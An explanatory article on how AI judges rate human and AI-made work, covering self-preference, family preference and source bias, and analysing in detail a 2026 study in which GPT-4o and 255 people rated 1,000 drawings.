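# Do AI Judges Recognise When Human Work Is Better Than AI Work?

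## What does it mean for an AI judge to prefer its own work?

An AI judge is an AI model that scores works or chooses the better of two. The works may be summaries, essays, computer code or pictures, made by people or by other models. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", because most judges are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers use judges to rank competing models and to produce scores for training new ones. In both uses, a model often grades its own output or that of a closely related model. If it scores that output too highly, the ranking is wrong and the new model is trained on inflated scores. Such overrating can also put human work at a disadvantage, which is why researchers in 2026 had OpenAI's GPT-4o and 255 people rate the same 1,000 drawings.

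### How an AI judge works

The developer gives the judge the work and a prompt that sets out what to look for and how to answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of models that grade mathematics, distinguishes two formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge marks each work on its own, which suits grading and feedback, where the absolute level matters. In pairwise ranking, it picks the better of two works, which is the usual way to collect preferences for training. Some developers now break the mark into a checklist. In *MDMR-Bench*, a set of test tasks for programs that combine several pictures into a new one, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) have the judge answer yes/no questions about each result. The score is the share of yes answers.

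When a judge chooses between two works, the order in which they appear can sway its choice. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked three language models to choose between two news summaries, then swapped the summaries and asked again. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Researchers can correct for this by asking in both orders and averaging the results, or by randomising the order.

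People use AI judges mostly because they are faster and cheaper than human raters. According to *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), human evaluation is still the "gold standard" for pictures, but new image models now appear so quickly that studies with human raters struggle to keep up. A model can compare thousands of pairs in the time it takes to recruit a dozen volunteers.

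*Draw and Tell* (Khan, Chen and Song, November 2026) is a good example of current practice. Khan, Chen and Song trained two existing image generators to write a description of each picture while drawing it, to test whether this made the pictures finer. Their preference results come from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which judged each pair of pictures in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. Claude saw the two pictures side by side, labelled only A and B, with the sides randomised and the makers' names hidden. It chose the picture with the better fine detail or declared a tie, scored both from 0 to 10, and gave a short reason.

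Across all pairs, Claude preferred the new version of the first generator to a control version in 48.1% of cases and the control in 40.9%; the rest were ties. For the second generator, the figures were 47.7% and 42.2%. (The charts in the main text show only the most favourable of four runs for each generator, where the margins are wider: 49.5% to 38.4% and 55.2% to 36.3%.) When Claude instead rated pictures from the first generator one at a time, from 0 to 5, the new version scored 3.70 and the control 3.69, so the choice of format can affect whether a difference appears. Position also had a small effect on Claude, which chose the left-hand picture in 54% of the pairs it decided. A second judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, chose the right-hand one in 72%.

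### Whose picture is it?

Claude had made none of those pictures, so self-preference could not arise there. With pictures, it is often hard to say whether it could. A judge of pictures is a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input (many papers call it a "multimodal LLM" or "MLLM"). It converts the picture into numbers that it can process alongside words, then writes its answer one piece of text at a time. An image generator turns text into a picture. Most generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise from pictures step by step, so that they can later start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a prompt. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, describe the two as separate lines of research with different designs, which have begun to merge. *Beyond Language Modeling*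 (2026) distinguishes "understanding-only" models, which produce only text, from "unified" ones, which also produce images. GPT-4o moved towards the unified kind in March 2025, when OpenAI gave it new image abilities.

So "its own images" can mean several things. For an understanding-only judge the phrase has no literal meaning, because the judge cannot draw. For a unified model it means pictures from the same network. In ordinary talk it often means pictures from a separate generator that the same company sells. *MDMR-Bench* is a case in point. Google's Gemini-3-Pro writes the checklist questions and answers them, and among the generators it grades is Google's Nano Banana Pro. Google also calls that generator Gemini 3 Pro Image, but a shared name does not settle whether judge and generator are one model. (Nano Banana Pro came second, behind OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.)

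It helps to distinguish between work made by the AI judge itself, work made by a related model, and work made by any machine.

In *EduIllustrate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and GPT-5 each produced illustrated teaching explanations and then graded the whole set. Gemini scored its own explanations 9.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5 did. GPT-5 scored its own 20.6 points higher than Gemini did, and ranked itself first, while Gemini ranked it last. If one judge were more generous overall, that would explain one of these differences but not both. This suggests self-preference, but without human ratings of the same explanations, we cannot tell which judge was more accurate.

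Two models are related if they share a developer or training data, or if one was trained on the other's output. A judge's favour towards related models is called family preference. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far judges favour models trained on text written by the judge or its relatives. The favour score averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had written the text, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from another series in the same family had. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested vision-language models that graded image captions and found signs of favour in nine of 12 pairings of different models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

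AI judges do not always favour models from their own family. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), another test of image generators, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Google's Nano Banana Pro an average of 6.80 out of 10, while GPT-5 gave it 7.13. Gemini also scored OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 slightly higher (7.65) than GPT-5 did (7.55). Both judges ranked the generators in the same order.

The widest relation between a judge and a work covers anything a machine made. A judge shows source bias if it rates works higher or lower than people do depending on whether a human or a machine made them. Source bias is easy to mistake for self-preference because a judge that favours all machine work will also favour its own. Researchers can't tell the two apart if they compare the judge's work only with human work, so they also need to include works from other models.

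Self-preference here means that a judge rates its own output higher, relative to other work, than the quality of that output warrants. Panickssery and colleagues use the word for any case in which a model favours its own outputs over texts by people or other models, but they describe the bias more narrowly, as one where human raters see no difference in quality. The narrower sense is more useful because a model that writes the best summary and gives it the top mark has made no mistake.

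Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from that of other models or people. It is separate from self-preference, since a model could have either without the other. For example, a model could favour its own texts because they happen to have features it scores highly, even if it couldn't identify them as its own. Panickssery and colleagues stress that neither term implies that a model has any notion of itself. "Self" means only that the same model wrote and judged the text.

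### People as the yardstick

A drawing has no right answer to check against, so researchers rely on human ratings to decide what its quality "warrants". These are probably the best authority for works that people are meant to look at and enjoy. The relevant measure is the quality gap, which is the difference between the average ratings people give to human work and to AI work when they aren't told who made it. The gap can favour either.

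The first weakness of this yardstick is that tastes differ. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces twice, a week apart, to separate stable personal taste from noise. Personal taste accounted for about 75% of the taste they measured for the artworks, against 40% for the faces. Any two women's ratings of the artworks correlated at only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Abstract art is probably an extreme case. Even so, a judge that disagrees with one person about a painting is doing what another person might also do.

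Average ratings are much more stable than individual ones. In the same experiment, the mean ratings of the artworks had a reliability of 0.92 out of 1, even though individuals agreed only weakly. This is a good reason to compare an AI judge with the average of many people, although people can disagree a great deal even when their average is stable.

Khan and colleagues found the same limit when they compared Claude with 12 volunteers from among their laboratory's members and alumni. A volunteer's answer matched Claude's 47.6% of the time, and two volunteers who saw the same pair matched each other 48.9% of the time. Claude agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, which seems to be both good news for the judge and a sign that the differences were small and the human answers an imprecise standard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) takes the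 more pessimistic view that where human raters lack consensus, their ratings may be too noisy to serve as the truth, and that judges trained on those ratings inherit their faults.

The other weakness is prejudice about who made the work. In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed 65 people pairs of paintings, one labelled "human-created" and the other "AI-generated". AI had made all the paintings, and each carried both labels equally often. On a seven-point scale, paintings averaged 5.29 under the human label and 4.87 under the AI label. The side-by-side display probably enlarged the effect, as Wang and colleagues concede. But *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), which pools earlier experiments, also found small to moderate effects in the same direction, though they varied a good deal between studies.

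Careful studies hide the labels that say whether a work is human or AI, but people can still guess. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people sorted 50 pictures into human and AI work and were also asked for a favourite. The median score was 60%, not far above chance. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their own favourite, and this pattern held for both AI-made and human-made favourites. The data cannot show which judgement influences the other. People may assume that a picture they enjoy was made by a human, or they may enjoy a picture less once they suspect it was made by AI. In the second case, some prejudice against AI work survives even in blind ratings and makes the quality gap between human and AI work look larger than it should. That gap may not always favour humans, since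 the two most popular favourites in the test were both AI-made.

### Three judges and one set of drawings

This invented example shows how to compare an AI judge with people, and that the comparison alone proves little. Suppose people rate drawings from 1 to 7 without being told who made each one. The human drawings average 4.0 and the AI drawings 3.0, so the quality gap is 1.0. Three AI judges then rate the same drawings.

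| Rater | Human drawings | AI drawings | Gap (human minus AI) | People's gap minus judge's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | |
| Judge A | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Judge B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Judge C | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Judge A is lenient, meaning it gives higher scores to everything. It adds two points to every average, so the gap between them stays the same. Leniency by itself therefore favours no source. Judge B does not detect the gap, and Judge C reverses the order.

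Notice how misleading the scores for the AI drawings would be on their own. Judges A and B give those drawings exactly the same mark, and Judge C, which departs furthest from people, gives them the lowest mark of the three. The last column avoids the trap by subtracting one gap from the other:

(people's human score − people's AI score) − (judge's human score − judge's AI score)

The result is also how many more points the judge gives the AI drawings than people do, minus how many more it gives the human drawings than people do. Judge C gives the AI drawings 1.5 points more than people do and the human drawings the same score as people do, so its result is 1.5. Leniency cancels out because it adds the same amount to both.

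The last column can't be read as a scale of self-preference, with Judge A showing none and Judge C the most. One reason is that the table doesn't show who made the AI drawings. If they came from another company's generator, Judge C had no work of its own in the set to prefer. Its 1.5 might then reflect source bias or just a different taste. Perhaps Judge C rewards clean lines, the AI drawings happen to have cleaner lines, and it would reward an equally neat human drawing just as well.

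A judge that gave 5.0 to every drawing would also produce Judge B's row, including the 1.0. It would favour nobody, but it would fail to distinguish good drawings from bad ones. A judge that keeps its marks within a narrow band has a milder form of this problem. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI judge's ratings of academic papers mostly fell at 6 and 7. A narrow band shrinks every gap, including the one between human and AI work, even when the judge puts the works in the right order.

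Judge A's zero doesn't show that it is unbiased either. Suppose Judge A spreads its marks twice as widely as people do. Without any favouritism, its gap would then have been 2.0, so the 1.0 in the table would hide a full point of favour towards the AI drawings. To show self-preference in any of the three judges, a researcher would need, at the very least, drawings by the judge and by other models that people rate as equally good.

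## What happened when GPT-4o and people rated the same 1,000 drawings?

Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, tested whether an image generator can match people at imagining and drawing something new. They collected ratings of 1,000 drawings from 255 people and from GPT-4o. People rated the human drawings clearly higher than the AI ones, but GPT-4o, given the same instructions, gave both kinds similar scores. When its prompt also included a few drawings with people's scores, it ranked the groups of drawings in the same order as people did.

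The study appeared in *Advanced Science* in March 2026. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) posted an earlier version under the same title in November 2025. That version lacks the condition with examples, so it contains only half of the result on GPT-4o.

### Where the drawings came from

The drawing task adapts the Test of Creative Imagery Abilities, which Jankowska and Karwowski designed to measure visual imagination (*Measuring creative imagery abilities*, 2015). In the original test, a person looks at seven unfinished figures and lists whatever each one brings to mind. The person then picks an idea, develops it into something more unusual, draws it and gives it a title. Trained judges follow a manual and award 0, 1 or 2 points each for vividness, originality and how far the drawing transforms the starting figure. An ordinary object drawn realistically gets 0 for originality.

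Rondini and colleagues changed much of this procedure. They used 12 abstract shapes, six of them new, and showed each for 45 seconds. Participants listed their ideas, chose one and had two minutes to draw it. The researchers didn't tell them that the task was about creativity, whereas people taking the original test are told to think of unusual ideas. The original test also had no time limits, because Jankowska and Karwowski thought that timed tests reward mental speed. These changes make it hard to compare the drawings with results from the original test, but they don't undermine a comparison of judges, since every judge rated the same drawings.

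With 12 shapes each, 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists produced 324 and 312 drawings. The paper gives the total as 660 instead of 636, but this doesn't affect the results because the counts for the final set add up to 1,000.

The AI drawings came from Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator that the company Stability AI released in 2023. Rondini and colleagues first trained it further on the human drawings, so that it would draw in a similar style. An add-on called ControlNet then made it build each picture around one of the 12 shapes. For one group of AI drawings, the prompt also contained an idea, such as "whale" or "camping tent", which a program picked at random from the participants' lists. The other group had no such help. After removing pictures with colours, text or marks that looked like text, the team had four groups:

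| Group | Drawings | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Artists | 283 | By hand, from an abstract shape |
| Non-artists | 265 | By hand, from an abstract shape |
| AI with human ideas | 230 | Stable Diffusion XL, from the shape and a person's idea |
| Unaided AI | 222 | Stable Diffusion XL, from the shape alone |

The extra training makes this a better test of a judge than most. AI pictures often have a recognisable polish, and a judge could simply reward that. Here the image generator had learned to imitate two-minute pencil sketches, and its drawings passed a separate test in which people tried to tell them from the human ones.

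### How people and GPT-4o rated them

The human raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each saw 120 "simple pencil drawings" in random order, 30 from each of the four groups, without being told who had made them. They scored each drawing from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely") on five dimensions: liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics, and curiosity and interest. Every drawing received about 30 ratings.

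GPT-4o also rated every drawing 30 times. Its prompt contained the instructions that people had received and an instruction to behave like a person in an online rating task. In a second round, the prompt for each run also included four in-context examples, which are rated samples that show a model how to judge without further training. The examples were one drawing from each group, each with the rating of one randomly chosen person.

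Rondini and colleagues combined the five dimensions into a "creativity score" using factor analysis, a method that looks for a common factor behind several measures. For people, a single factor accounted for 81.8% of the variation in the five scores, so someone who liked a drawing usually also found it vivid, original and interesting. This makes the creativity score close to a measure of general approval, and the paper's conclusions about creativity may not be specific to creativity.

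### What people preferred

People rated the artists' drawings highest, followed by those of the non-artists, the AI with human ideas, and the unaided AI. In the statistical model, the artists' lead was 0.35 over the non-artists, 0.43 over the AI with human ideas and 0.83 over the unaided AI. The gap between the two AI groups (0.40) was slightly larger than the gap between artists and non-artists. The difference between the non-artists and the AI with human ideas was only 0.07, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual .05 threshold (p = .052).

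Silvia Rondini and colleagues conclude from this that the model with human ideas performed on a par with non-expert people. That is somewhat generous to the model, because a p-value of .052 is poor evidence that two groups are equal, and the non-artists were significantly ahead on three of the five dimensions (originality, aesthetics and curiosity). Still, the gap was small enough to surprise Rondini, who told the science magazine Nautilus that she would have liked a larger one so that she could say outright that the models are not creative.

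The comparison between people and the image generator has some weaknesses. The prompt asked Stable Diffusion XL for "Children monochromatic" drawings, while the human drawings came from adults. Participants could also choose the best idea from their own lists, while the generator received a random one. These choices may explain part of the quality gap, which weakens claims about what AI can draw. They matter much less for assessing GPT-4o as a judge, because it rated the same pictures as the human raters.

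The human ratings are a good standard for comparison. Rondini and colleagues split each drawing's ratings into two random halves, compared the averages, and repeated this 5,000 times. Reliability ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 out of 1, depending on the dimension. The raters also filled in a questionnaire on how strongly they respond to art. Those with high scores gave everything higher marks, but they ranked the four groups in the same order as the other raters did.

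### GPT-4o missed most of the gap

Without examples, GPT-4o gave all four groups higher scores than people did. Its scores for human and AI drawings did not differ significantly (p = .15), though it gave the unaided AI the lowest scores on every dimension. It did not consistently distinguish among the other three groups. The non-artists scored highest on vividness, and the AI with human ideas scored significantly higher than the other groups on originality and curiosity.

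A p-value of .15 doesn't by itself show that GPT-4o disagreed with people, because its gap could have been real but too small or too noisy to reach significance. To establish a disagreement, its gap has to be compared directly with people's. Rondini and colleagues did this in the preprint, using only people and GPT-4o, and found that the two patterns of scores across the four groups differed significantly (p < .001). The published version adds GPT-4o with examples to the same analysis and reaches the same result. So GPT-4o did miss a difference that people saw. People also separated the groups more strongly. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how well the data support a difference between the groups, was 376 for people and 42 for GPT-4o.

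The press release describes the results differently. Under the heading "Unanimity among evaluators", IDIBELL's *Human creativity still surpasses “creative” generative AI, according to recent research* reports that a group of people and "two AIs" all ranked the artists first, then the general population, then the human-guided AI model, then the unguided one. IDIBELL is a biomedical research institute near Barcelona and one of the institutions behind the study. UBneuro, the University of Barcelona's neuroscience institute, published much the same text. The "two AIs" were one model, GPT-4o, with and without examples. It produced that order only with examples. Without them, it failed to tell most of the groups apart. That result is more interesting for anyone who plans to use an AI judge, because many judges work without examples.

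### Agreement about individual drawings

Without examples, GPT-4o didn't agree closely with people about individual drawings either. The correlation between their scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.44 across the five dimensions. With examples, it rose to between 0.57 and 0.68.

The paper contradicts itself about which dimension had the best agreement. In the results, Rondini and colleagues attach the 0.44 to aesthetics. In the discussion, they write that agreement was highest for vividness, followed by liking and aesthetics. Their own test statistics settle the matter. To compare two correlations, they used Fisher's test, which converts each correlation r into

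z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and divides the difference between the two z values by √(2 / (n − 3)), where n is the number of drawings. They report that examples improved agreement on every dimension, with test values of −7.97 or stronger. With n = 1,000, a rise from 0.44 to 0.68 gives exactly −7.97. The 0.68 belongs to vividness, the dimension with the best agreement once GPT-4o had examples, so the 0.44 must belong to vividness too. If it belonged to aesthetics, the rise would have been from 0.44 to 0.57, and the test value would have been only −3.9.

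The figures marked "about" in this table are correlations that the text leaves out, reconstructed with the same formula from the tests that compare one dimension with another.

| Dimension | Reliability of people's average | GPT-4o without examples | GPT-4o with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Liking | 0.83 | about 0.31 | between 0.57 and 0.68 |
| Aesthetics | 0.77 | about 0.27 | 0.57 |
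| Curiosity | 0.77 | about 0.19 | between 0.57 and 0.68 |
| Originality | 0.80 | 0.13 | between 0.57 and 0.68 |

Noise in the averaged human ratings explains very little of GPT-4o's low correlation with them on originality. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, explains that a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. The human originality ratings have a reliability of 0.80, so the ceiling is √0.80, or about 0.89, far above GPT-4o's 0.13.

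Leniency can't explain the low correlation either, because adding a point to every drawing's rating wouldn't change it, and neither would shrinking all the differences between ratings by the same factor. With a correlation of 0.13, GPT-4o's originality ratings were almost unrelated to people's.

### What four examples changed

When given examples, GPT-4o ranked the groups in the same order as people did: artists, non-artists, AI with human ideas, and unaided AI. The chi-squared statistic for differences between the groups rose from 42 without examples to 355 with them, close to the 376 for people. However, the examples may have given away the answers.

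The examples came from the same 1,000 drawings that GPT-4o was rating, and Rondini and colleagues mention no rule to stop a drawing from being used as an example when it was also the one being rated. If there was no such rule, an artist's drawing had a 1 in 283 chance of appearing among its own examples in any one run, and the chances for the other groups were similar. Over all 30,000 runs, we should expect about 120 such cases, or one in 250 runs. Even then, GPT-4o would have seen only one person's opinion of the drawing, so this overlap is far too small to produce the improvement.

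A more serious possibility is that GPT-4o learned from the examples which kind of drawing people mark down. Every prompt contained one drawing from each group with its human rating, and the unaided AI drawing had the lowest rating on average. GPT-4o could then have marked down any drawing that resembled it. That would restore the human order of the four groups without making GPT-4o any better at judging one artist's drawing against another's. It would also raise the correlations, because they pool all four groups. Correlations within each group would be much more informative, because recognising only the type of drawing would not raise them.

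The examples might also have helped simply by showing GPT-4o the range of drawings in the collection. A human rater saw 120 drawings and could get a sense of what counted as good among them. Without examples, GPT-4o had to score each sketch on its own, perhaps against all the pictures it was trained on. The four examples gave it a few drawings to compare each sketch with, which might have helped even without the scores. Rondini and colleagues could have tested this by showing the same four drawings with no scores, or with the scores shuffled. If GPT-4o had improved just as much, it would have needed only to see the range of drawings, not how people scored them.

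The improvement is still useful in practice. A developer who wants an AI judge to agree with people has good reason to try giving it a handful of rated examples. But we don't know what GPT-4o learned from the examples, so we should be careful about saying it recovered human judgement.

### Why one analysis is more cautious about the recovery

Rondini and colleagues analysed the creativity scores in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. Most of the figures so far come from linear mixed models, which are regressions that account for related ratings, such as those of the same drawing. In these models, GPT-4o with examples clearly distinguished between the groups.

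The other method was a beta regression, which suits scores with a fixed minimum and maximum. GPT-4o with examples again ranked the groups in the same order as people did, but the confidence intervals around its scores were so wide that Rondini and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups. The intervals for people's scores were narrow. The researchers conclude that people agreed with each other about each group, while GPT-4o's ratings were "scattered across pretty much the whole range of possible scores".

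Random scatter is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it mostly averages out over this many ratings. Even the smallest group, the unaided AI, has 222 drawings with 30 ratings each. In the most extreme case, where GPT-4o always gave half of these drawings the lowest possible score and the other half the highest, the 95% interval around the group's average would cover only about 13% of the scale.

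The number of raters is a more likely explanation. The beta regression assumes that each rater has a personal level of generosity, and with 255 people it can estimate how generous people are in general. But if it counted all the runs of GPT-4o, a single model, as one rater, it had only one example from which to estimate how generous such raters are. More ratings from GPT-4o would hardly help, just as thousands of essays marked by one French teacher would tell you little about how strictly French teachers mark in general.

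If this is right, the two methods address different questions. The mixed models test whether GPT-4o scored the groups differently with this prompt and these drawings, and it did. The intervals in the beta regression also include uncertainty about how high or low a rater of this type would score overall. That uncertainty moves all four groups up or down together, so the intervals can overlap heavily even when the order of the groups is clear. The recovery is probably real for GPT-4o in this experiment, but data from one AI model can't show whether AI judges in general would respond to examples in the same way.

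The beta regression also found no overall difference in generosity between people and GPT-4o (p = .99), although the preprint's mixed model found that GPT-4o gave significantly higher ratings (p < .001). The lack of raters would also explain this. Rondini and colleagues calculated the creativity score separately for people, for GPT-4o and for GPT-4o with examples, which may have removed some of the difference in rating level before the regression. The p-value of .99 is therefore weak evidence against GPT-4o being more lenient than people.

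A third analysis gives a better sense of how much closer the examples brought GPT-4o's ratings to people's. A clustering program sorted all the ratings into two groups by their pattern across the five dimensions, with no information about who had given them. About two-thirds of the human ratings fell into one group, along with just over half of GPT-4o's ratings with examples and less than a fifth of its ratings without them.

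### Did GPT-4o prefer its own creations?

The result without examples cannot be due to self-preference, because GPT-4o made none of the drawings. All the AI drawings came from Stable Diffusion XL, another company's model, after extra training on human sketches. Family preference is a poor explanation too. Both models probably learned from large collections of captioned pictures, but so did most models that deal with images, so this hardly makes them closely related.

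Nor did anyone ask GPT-4o who had made the drawings. The experiment therefore has no bearing on self-recognition, which other researchers have tested directly.

Source bias is a better description, but only partly accurate. GPT-4o did rate the AI drawings more highly relative to the human ones than people did. However, a judge that can't tell good drawings from bad ones shrinks every quality gap, whoever made the drawings. This helps the AI when people prefer the human drawings, as they did here, but would help the humans if people preferred the AI drawings.

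The scores for originality and curiosity are harder to explain this way. On both measures, GPT-4o rated the AI with human ideas significantly above the human groups, while people rated it below them. A judge that fails to see a difference should give roughly equal scores rather than reverse the order. This reversal is the study's best evidence that something about these AI drawings appealed to GPT-4o and not to people.

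GPT-4o can't have favoured these drawings merely because a machine made them, since it gave its lowest marks to the unaided AI. The two AI groups came from the same generator with the same extra training, but one had an idea like "whale" in the prompt. Perhaps GPT-4o rewarded drawings with a subject it could easily name. That is speculation, but a simple test would be to have GPT-4o name the subject of every drawing, human or AI, and check whether the drawings it could name got higher marks. If they did, the apparent source bias would be a preference for recognisable subjects.

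### Thirty runs of one model are not thirty raters

Rondini and colleagues ran GPT-4o 30 times per drawing to match the number of human ratings. Variation among the human ratings reflects the tastes of 30 different people, whereas variation among GPT-4o's ratings shows how much one model's answers differ by chance when the drawing and instructions stay the same. *From Prompts to Constructs* lists this among the common errors in research with language models, because treating many outputs from one model as if they came from independent participants makes the sample look larger than it is and the confidence intervals too narrow.

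Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works out how little the extra runs can add. The tutorial splits the variation in AI ratings into parts. One part, S, is the real difference between works, on which different prompts and models agree. The rest is error. Some of it arises because different wordings of the prompt put the works in a different order (P), some because different models do (M), some from particular combinations of prompt and model (C), and some from chance variation between runs (R). For p prompts, m models and r runs, the reliability of the ranking is

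S / (S + P/p + M/m + C/(p × m) + R/(p × m × r))

With one prompt and one model, p and m are both 1, so more runs shrink only the last term. In Kishore's worked example, S is 1.089, P is 0.052, M is 0.154, C is 0.072 and R is 0.108. A single run has a reliability of 0.74. Five runs raise it to 0.78, and by the same formula 30 runs raise it to 0.79, which is close to the maximum. One run each from three different models gives 0.87 with a tenth as many runs. The data are simulated, so these numbers are not estimates for GPT-4o, but the same reasoning applies to any judge.

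In the same example, repeated runs of a single model with a single prompt agreed with each other at 0.91 to 0.94, which is high but doesn't measure whether another model would agree. Kishore also built a hidden preference for longer answers into the simulated AI ratings. The average of those ratings across three models and four prompts still correlated with the human ratings at 0.88, and the preference showed up only in a check for a link between length and the difference between AI and human scores. A similar check on the drawings, using the amount of detail or how easily the subject can be named instead of length, would show whether GPT-4o rated drawings higher for something that people ignored.

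Despite this problem, the finding that GPT-4o failed to distinguish human from AI drawings still holds, because an inflated sample tends to produce false differences, and GPT-4o's ratings showed none. I would put less weight on the reversal for originality and curiosity, because it comes from one model and one prompt, and a differently worded prompt might not reproduce it. The improvement with examples has the same limitation, but it is so large that the prompt's wording is unlikely to explain it.

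### Why did GPT-4o miss the gap?

Rondini and colleagues explain these results by how GPT-4o was trained. They argue that it learned about pictures mainly by matching them with descriptive text, which teaches a model what a picture contains but not whether people would find it original or intriguing. Those judgements depend on prior knowledge and cultural context, which descriptions leave out. If this explanation is right, GPT-4o's ratings should match people's best on dimensions close to visible features, such as vividness, and worst on originality and curiosity.

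The data follow that pattern, and noisy human ratings don't explain it, because those ratings were about as reliable for originality as for liking. The order of the dimensions therefore gives the explanation some support. But liking, which came second, is a problem. Rondini and colleagues include it among the judgements that GPT-4o's training does not teach, then a few lines later group it with vividness as a dimension grounded in visible features and descriptive language. Because the explanation can place liking on either side, its fit with the results is weaker evidence for it.

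The experiment did not vary the training, so it can't show that training on descriptions was the cause. To test this, researchers would need to compare models that differ in their training and little else.

Rondini and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o perceives pictures in a fundamentally different way from people and lacks their awareness of context. The condition with examples points the other way. Four scored sketches can't give a model life experience or a new way of seeing, yet they raised the correlation for originality from 0.13 to at least 0.57. If GPT-4o had been unable to perceive whatever people respond to, the examples could hardly have helped so much. More likely, it could already pick up many of the relevant differences but didn't weigh them as people do until it had examples. The researchers acknowledge that examples partly make up for the missing context, but I think the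 result counts against their explanation more than they allow.

It also raises doubts about their view that pictures pose a problem that text does not. Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, cite an experiment by Organisciak and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored written answers to a creativity test. Its scores correlated with people's at 0.53 without examples and 0.66 with them. GPT-4o with examples reached 0.57 to 0.68 on the drawings, which is about the same. The tasks and models differ, so this is a rough comparison. Still, the gap between text and pictures seems to appear mostly when the model is given no examples.

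### Both models are old

Stable Diffusion XL dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Rondini and colleagues give a good reason for using an older generator. They needed a model they could train on the human drawings and tie to the abstract shapes, which the newer commercial models don't allow. That reason doesn't apply to the judge, which only had to look at a picture and return five numbers. But newer judges have problems too. Compared with people, the six that Orwig and Beaty tested gave higher scores to AI images and lower scores to hand-drawn sketches.

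The choice of generator makes a great deal of difference. *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) gave 14 recent models a similar task. Each model started from a shape that it could not erase and drew around it step by step, looking at the canvas after every turn. Twelve people rated each drawing without being told that some came from AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI drawings averaged 0.56 for creativity and a sample of 300 human drawings averaged 0.41. Eleven of the 14 models scored above the human average, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 0.81.

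The two studies differ in more than how new their models are. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender asked for the most original drawing possible, a far better request than "Children monochromatic drawing", and told raters to judge the idea and ignore technical skill. People also found the AI drawings harder to recognise than the human ones (0.45 against 0.53). Raters scored each drawing separately, so their scores don't reflect how often the models repeated themselves, as GPT-6 Astra did by drawing a snail in 24% of its attempts.

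Even so, the human lead in the 2026 drawings seems to come from Stable Diffusion XL and its instructions, and to be a poor guide to what current models can do. The marks we should expect from a judge therefore depend on which drawings it rates. A judge that gives human and AI work the same marks is too generous to the AI on the drawings of Rondini and colleagues, but would be too generous to the humans on those from *PainterBench*.

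## How closely do other AI judges of images agree with people?

GPT-4o's scores for individual drawings were only weakly related to people's when it was given no examples. In March and April 2026, Orwig and Beaty tested six newer vision-language models, also without examples, and found much closer agreement. The correlations with human ratings of creativity ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 for AI-generated images and from 0.29 to 0.68 for hand-drawn sketches. These results are encouraging for ranking pictures of the same kind, but they don't show whether the models are fair to human work.

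### Six newer models without examples

DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI image generator, made the 992 AI images from short sets of words that people wrote. Three trained raters scored each image for creativity from 1 to 5. The 1,500 sketches came from a larger collection in which people turned an unfinished shape into a drawing. About 50 trained raters had split the scoring of that collection, and a statistical model adjusted the scores for how strict each rater was. Each AI model rated one picture at a time with a whole number from 1 to 5.

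| Model | Correlation with people, AI images | Correlation with people, sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The choice of judge matters more for sketches. The starting shape also matters, as GLM-5v Turbo's correlation was 0.66 for sketches that grew from one shape and 0.36 for those that grew from another. A judge that does well on one set of drawings may therefore do much worse on another.

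Orwig and Beaty also calculated each picture's edge density, which is the share of its pixels that lie on a sharp boundary between light and dark. This is a crude measure of how much there is in the picture. Edge density correlated only weakly with people's ratings of the AI images (0.17), but its correlation with their ratings of the sketches was 0.64, higher than that of five of the six models. After Orwig and Beaty removed the effect of edge density, the models' correlations for the sketches fell to between 0.17 (GPT-5.4 Mini) and 0.56 (Gemini 3 Flash). The better models had picked up something besides the amount of drawing, but the raw correlations overstate how well they judged the sketches.

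Step-by-step reasoning did not help. In the three models that can write out their reasoning before answering, switching it on changed their correlations with people's ratings by between +0.012 and −0.075. The reasoning was still closely connected to the models' ratings, since another model that read only the text, with all digits removed, predicted them with a correlation of 0.82. The more a model wrote about visual quality, the higher its rating tended to be compared with people's, especially for AI images, while more writing about originality tended to go with a lower rating.

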